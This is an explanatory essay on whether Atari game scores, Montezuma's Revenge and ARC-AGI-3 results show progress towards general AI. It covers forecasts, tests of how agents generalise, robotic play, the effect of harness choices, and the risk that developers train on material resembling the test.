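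Language models do much better when a game depends on memory. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a 20-room dungeon that an agent plays repeatedly and where it has to remember keys, hazards and treasure. Claude Opus 5, running in the coding tool Claude Code, reached the reference score in every trial, after 2.3 games on average, while the best human player needed five. But no agent worked out the whole map, and the Metaculus condition requires exploring every room.

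No system has yet combined the two abilities on Montezuma's Revenge. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a game-playing agent assisted by a language model, but tests it only in the first room. No developer appears to have claimed that a system meets the full condition, and Metaculus still listed the question as open on 20 June 2026.

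### Does reading about a game count as learning it?

A language model may have read about the rooms, keys and enemies of Montezuma's Revenge before it plays. Whether this disqualifies it depends on what "based on just visual inputs and standard controls" restricts. If the phrase covers only what the model receives during play, the model can use anything it has read. If the phrase also covers how the model learns the game, using a memorised walkthrough breaks the rule.

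The SAT test can support either reading. Its terms explicitly limit training data, allowing fewer than ten SAT exams but any amount of other mathematics. A lenient judge could argue that the author would have set a similar limit for the game if he had wanted one, while a strict judge could argue that the phrase about visual inputs is that limit. It is also unclear whether the 100 hours include recordings of other people's play, and a model could have trained on far more than 100 hours of those.

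The lenient reading seems closer to the purpose of a question about general AI, because turning written advice into skilled play is a general ability, and human players have manuals. But under that reading, a pass would not show that the system had learned from experience. *Playing With AI* (2026), which tests language models on the text adventure Zork, includes the caveat that walkthroughs may be in the models' training data. Rearranging the rooms would be a simple check, since it would make a memorised map useless.

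Go-Explore scored 15 times as many points with game knowledge as without it. Game knowledge has helped language models less so far, because their main difficulty is control. A model can read in a walkthrough that it should jump to the pole, but it still has to time the jump.

### The community's date

The median forecast moved about 25 years earlier between early 2020 and 2023 and has since moved later. The table gives the dates by which the community put the chance at 50%, and at 25% and 75% where available.

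| Date of forecast | Source | 50% date | 25% to 75% dates | Months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | The Decoder | about 2051 | – | about 370 |
| By July 2023 | The Decoder | January 2026 | – | 30 or more |
| 22 February 2025 | Metaculus | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 32 |
| 18 July 2025 | Metaculus | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 21 |
| 31 August 2025 | Metaculus | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 |
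| 30 October 2025 | Anthony | 17 October 2027 | – | 24 |
| 20 June 2026 | Metaculus | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 |
| 26 July 2026 | Metaculus | 23 August 2028 | – | 25 |

From mid-2025, the median forecast date stayed about two years away even as language models improved greatly. Forecasters may think a well-funded laboratory could meet the Montezuma's Revenge condition but has little reason to train a language model on one old game. The median is a forecast of when a system will pass all four tests, which could be well after people start calling AI systems generally intelligent.

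Some forecasters blame the Atari test for the delay. The blogger who considered the question satisfied in spirit singled it out as the reason the question was still open. A trader on the betting site Manifold bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. But none of the factors that Metaculus users had listed on the question's own page by 30 October 2025 concerned Atari. They included a war over Taiwan, the reliability of AI agents on long tasks, and delays in connecting to the power grid.

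Forecasts on a separate question also suggest that forecasters did not see the game as the main obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of learning, and in November 2025 its forecasters expected an AI to do this by 29 April 2026. That was about 18 months earlier than the date for the main question, despite the much tighter limit on play. The comparison is rough, because only 62 people had forecast on the separate question, against about 1,700 on the main one, and "learn to play" may be a lower bar than exploring every room.

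## General capability or benchmark engineering

Metaculus asked for skill at Montezuma's Revenge alongside conversation, common sense and mathematics, so an Atari score could never settle that question by itself. Commentators on DQN and Agent57 often gave such scores more weight. Their reasoning usually comes down to four steps:

1. The Atari games vary enough to stand in for the range of tasks that a general system would face.
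2. One learning method mastered all of them, and nobody tailored it to any single game.
3. A method that can do that is general.
4. Atari results are therefore a sign of progress towards general AI.

It is possible to accept the early steps and still reject the last, and the evidence does get weaker towards the end.

### How varied the games are

Most of the 57 games were chosen at random. MuZero, R2D2 and Never Give Up each scored below the human benchmark on five or six games, and those games differed between agents. If all 57 were versions of one task, agents this strong would not have failed on some of them.

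The games also have a lot in common. Each fits on one small screen, accepts one of 18 actions at a time and awards points that the emulator reads for the agent. None requires conversation. Aitchison and colleagues found that scores on only five games predict an agent's median over all 57 to within about 10%, because results on many of the games are correlated. The set therefore amounts to far fewer than 57 independent tests, although the median barely reflects outliers such as Pitfall. The games were varied by the standards of 2013, but they test a small part of what people can do.

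### One method for every game

DeepMind claimed from the start that it had not tailored its method to individual games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers seven games, "with no adjustment of the architecture or learning algorithm". DQN extended this to 49 games and Agent57 to 57, each with one group of settings. MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi as well as Atari, but it grew out of DeepMind's earlier board-game programs, so it is as much a case of a board-game method being extended to Atari as the reverse.

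Even with fixed settings, researchers can tailor a method more subtly, by fitting it to the whole collection of games. For instance, most agents don't learn from the real points. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual practice of turning every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. An agent trained this way treats a gain of 10 points the same as a gain of 1,000. The rule is the same in every game, so it doesn't violate a ban on game-specific knowledge. It works well when scores differ hugely between games, but it would be a poor choice for a task in which the size of a reward matters.

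Researchers can also tune a method to the summary statistic. Fan points out that a team can raise its median by adjusting settings to suit the games near the middle of the list, even if this leaves it with a poor mean. Conversely, Go-Explore had a higher mean than Agent57 because of enormous scores on a few games that are hard to explore, but it failed on Breakout, Boxing and Demon Attack.

Foley and colleagues add that ALE's designers meant it to compare how well methods generalise, but researchers now commonly develop methods on the same games on which they report results. Agent57's designers, for example, tested each change on ten of the 57 games. BBF's results on games outside its development set suggest that this practice does limited harm, but those were still Atari games that researchers had studied for a decade.

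The claim that agents have "mastered" Atari also needs qualifying, because an agent can beat the human baseline without beating the best players. Fan replaced the baseline with human world records. Agent57's mean score on that scale is 126%, but an agent can average over 100% and still lose to the record holder on many games. Fan concludes that the best agents are still far from superhuman.

A general method is also different from a general agent. As MIT Technology Review stressed when DeepMind announced Agent57, the agent has to retrain for each game. One method did learn every game, but that does not show what a trained copy can do with a task it has not practised.

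### When a game changes slightly

Foley and colleagues acknowledge that testing an agent on the game it trained on is reasonable if it will only ever play that game. Claims about reasoning or general ability need other tests, and researchers have varied the test conditions in several ways.

The mildest test is sticky actions, which Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed in 2018. With the usual setting, the emulator repeats the previous action one time in four. If an agent has memorised a route with ten changes of direction, the chance that all ten register on time is 0.75 to the power of ten, or about 6%, so the agent has to react to the screen. Good agents such as BBF cope with this, but the test only rules out memorised sequences. An agent can still react to the wrong things on the screen.

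Foley and colleagues looked for that problem in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Researchers cannot easily rearrange a game in ALE because it imitates the original console. The team therefore rewrote Breakout so they could pause it, move objects and resume play. They used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train one agent in the new version for 10 million steps and another for 50 million. The agent trained for longer averaged 777 points out of a possible 864. Each agent then had 30 attempts at every altered position, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

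| Altered position | What an agent that understands Breakout should do | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| One brick left, anywhere in the wall | Hit it quickly wherever it is | Took from about 20 steps to about 400, with no obvious pattern |
| Ball launched at an unusual angle | Catch it and play on | Coped well, though vertical launches gave the longer-trained agent more trouble |
| A tunnel through the wall, one brick short of complete | Aim at that brick | Hit the ball to the same places as usual |

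The tunnel test matters most, because a ball that gets above the wall quickly clears many bricks. DeepMind's researchers had suggested that a strong agent learns to dig tunnels for this reason. In the test, the agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right of the screen and the longer-trained agent tended to send it to the centre, wherever the gap was. Sometimes the longer-trained agent bounced the ball straight up and down off the middle of its paddle without making progress. The experiment shows that an agent can score 90% of the maximum and still have this weakness. It does not show how common the weakness is, because it covers only one game and one algorithm, with a single agent for each length of training.

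A larger set of tests alters the console's memory while a game runs. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 such variations on 16 games, and the collection had grown to more than 224 variations on more than 33 games by the time of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). Earlier researchers had shown that DQN failed on harder versions of its games, but people struggle with harder versions too, so the 2025 tests mostly made games easier.

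In Pong, agents played worse after researchers made a change that should have made winning easier. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to where the ball is, and the agents had learned to use that clue. They lost it when the researchers froze the opponent after it had returned the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents had seemed to be watching the ball.

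The researchers also tested people on 15 games with one variation each. They recruited 128 or 134 participants (the paper gives both figures), with at least eight per game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Of the standard agents, IMPALA lost the least performance on the variations, but it still lost more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

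These results exaggerate the gap somewhat. The researchers chose games on which most agents were known to fail and on which they expected people to hold steady. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Across a wider set of 17 games, IMPALA's average on the altered versions remained above the human baseline. Even so, a drop of more than half on an easier game is hard to explain if the agent has learned what the game is about. Agents that received a list of on-screen objects instead of raw pixels were unaffected by colour changes but mostly failed when the rules changed.

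A defender of the Atari results can reply that the method is what matters, since DQN or IMPALA would very probably learn the altered game if retrained on it. This is a fair defence of the third step of the argument, but it also implies that any generality belongs to the training procedure, which takes weeks or years of play to produce each new skill.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

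In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a Google researcher, defined skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, an engineer can get a system to almost any level of skill on a fixed task, so a high score does not show whether the system could learn a different one.

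Agent57's narrowest win was on Skiing, where it was about as skilled as the human tester but needed 41 years of play to the tester's two hours. In efficiency, this result is about as far from human level as any on the list.

The obvious objection is that the tester, like any adult, already knew about slopes, obstacles and steering. Chollet's definition allows for this by requiring a fair comparison to control for prior knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, tries to do so by building puzzles that need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

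A more practical objection is that efficiency matters only when practice is limited. An emulator runs far faster than the console, and a laboratory that wants a good Skiing player has no reason to care how many simulated years it takes. This is a good objection for any task with a fast and accurate simulator, but few tasks outside games have one, which is why some researchers have tested Atari agents outside the simulator.

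### Atari with a real joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays with an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera watches the screen. The team works at Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, and includes Carmack and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. The games still run in ALE, on a small computer with a five-inch display, so only the screen, camera and controls are physical. On-screen markers beside the picture change when the agent gains or loses points, so the camera can also pick up the reward.

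The main difference from the usual test, where the emulator pauses until the agent has chosen an action, is that the game keeps running while the system captures an image, processes it and moves the joystick. Those steps take about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time, not counting the time the network needs to decide.

Javed and colleagues' agent keeps the main ideas of DQN and uses the same settings for every game. It played Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo for five and a half hours each, with four or five runs per game. It improved on all six and needed no human help over about 145 hours. This is some of the better evidence that the methods are not tied to the emulator. But the researchers report average reward per step instead of scores compared with a human's, so their results don't show how well the robot played. They also cite earlier work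 in which robots learned directly in the physical world, including DayDreamer (2023), which applied an agent of the Dreamer family to real robots.

They then moved the trained agents to a second robot of identical design. Performance fell on all six games, most in those where timing matters. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but repeatedly missed the ball by a small margin. In a follow-up with two games, the agents improved again when they kept learning on the new robot. The method therefore worked on a robot as well as in an emulator, but the skill it produced got worse even when moved between two near-identical robots. Nobody has tested how an agent with hundreds of millions of frames of emulator practice would do on this equipment, which would be a more direct test of the famous Atari scores.

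### Unfamiliar games against first-time players

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, turns Chollet's distinction into a set of 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for the organisers' own tests and 55 are private for a competition. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, and the player has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a square. The player isn't given instructions or told the goal. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and most take a person a few minutes.

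The designers tried to make practice on one game useless for another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also ran random play for a million steps to make sure that it could not pass any level after the introductory one. An agent that starts with random moves, as DQN does, would therefore find almost nothing to learn from within the number of actions a person needs.

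The score compares actions, not just results. On each level it is

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1

On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the human took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure is the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical beginner would also score below 100%. An agent that finished every level but always used 26% more actions than the human would score 63%, so that score doesn't mean an agent solved 63% of the games.

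Scores rose very quickly. The figures below come from the same article, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Reported | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | Official test, best of four models at launch |
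| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 38.3% | OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Official test |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard harness, semi-private games, cost of $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness, with memory features that OpenAI designed |

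A harness is the software that passes the game to a model and manages the model's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol with no change to the model. The two figures in the table are further apart than that, so they may not come from the same games. OpenAI gives the example of one public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers it fair to use features open to every customer if the company did not develop them for this test, but unfair to use software built around the benchmark. He accepted that different settings for different companies make comparisons less exact.

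The Atari problem recurs in a clear form when models use software built for particular games. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% reflects the engineers' understanding of the game more than the model's.

The gains without such software may not come from general ability either. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize credits the model with stronger reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It output the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are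 consistent with training on this kind of game, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

The foundation suspects something similar happened to its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the code or named the test. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, even if the test puzzles are secret. Atari researchers adjusted their designs to 57 known games, while developers of language models may be able to train on a whole genre of puzzles in advance, which is harder to detect.

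It is also unclear which ability the games measure. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports a test, separate from its main benchmark, with five new text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five. This suggests that much of the early difficulty came from working with space on a grid rather than from discovering rules. However, the conversion to text was imperfect because some puzzles depend on their layout. Clearing a level is also an easier standard than clearing it in few actions.

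The systems that lead on unfamiliar games are language models, which came out of a different line of research and still play real-time Atari games badly. The systems that mastered Atari would almost certainly score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Reinforcement learning, the wider field that DQN belongs to, may well have contributed to the newer models, and The Decoder names it as a plausible source of Opus 5's gains. Even if it did, this shared principle would not make Atari scores a measure of the newer systems' progress.

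### Whether the milestone predicted anything

If Atari skill were a step towards general AI, researchers who expected it early might also expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their 2019 survey. They related each person's forecast of the time until a 50% chance of a milestone to the same person's forecast of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI, both on a logarithmic scale. They ran the analysis twice, each time adjusting in a different way for some milestones being harder than others.

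The estimated effect was 0.067 in one analysis (p = 0.695) and 0.045 in the other (p = 0.785). An effect of 1 would mean that people who put HLMI twice as far away also put the milestones twice as far away, whereas an effect of 0.067 means they put the milestones only about 5% further away. With a standard error of 0.165, the range runs from about 16% nearer to about 31% further away, which is consistent with a modest link but not a close one.

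This finding is only about people's beliefs, which can be unconnected even when the things they describe are connected. It also pools 22 milestones, and only 36 of the 782 forecasts were about Atari. A better test would be whether people who forecast milestones accurately had different views on HLMI, which Zhang and colleagues said they would examine once more milestones had resolved.

Changes in the group forecasts also suggest that researchers did not treat the Atari milestone and HLMI as evidence about each other. Between 2016 and 2019, the Atari date moved much closer by the median parameters method, while the HLMI date went from 2058 to 2060, though the definition of HLMI changed slightly in 2019. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved much closer while the Atari date hardly changed. In 2016, researchers had put the all-games milestone some 36 years before HLMI, so few can have regarded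 it as the last step.

Even within Atari, reaching the all-games milestone did not mean that agents could learn efficiently enough to reach the 20-minute one. The 2016 respondents expected the 20-minute milestone about two years before the all-games one. Agent57 reached the all-games milestone in 2020, at least on the standard games, but no published agent had clearly reached the 20-minute one by 2026.

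The survey's question about a random computer game is much nearer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Grace and colleagues asked when a system would match a novice at such a game, even a difficult one, with under ten minutes of play. The system may train on other games first, so this question, unlike the Atari ones, tests whether it can carry over what it has learned. Because the game is chosen at random, researchers also can't spend years fitting a method to it, which was the main route to success on Atari. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within 12.4 years, or by late 2028.

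ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing that question, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the forecast was reasonable for turn-based puzzles. A model that scores 62.7% against strong first-time players may already match an ordinary novice at them. But a randomly selected computer game would often run in real time, and the leading language models of 2026 were still weak at such games.
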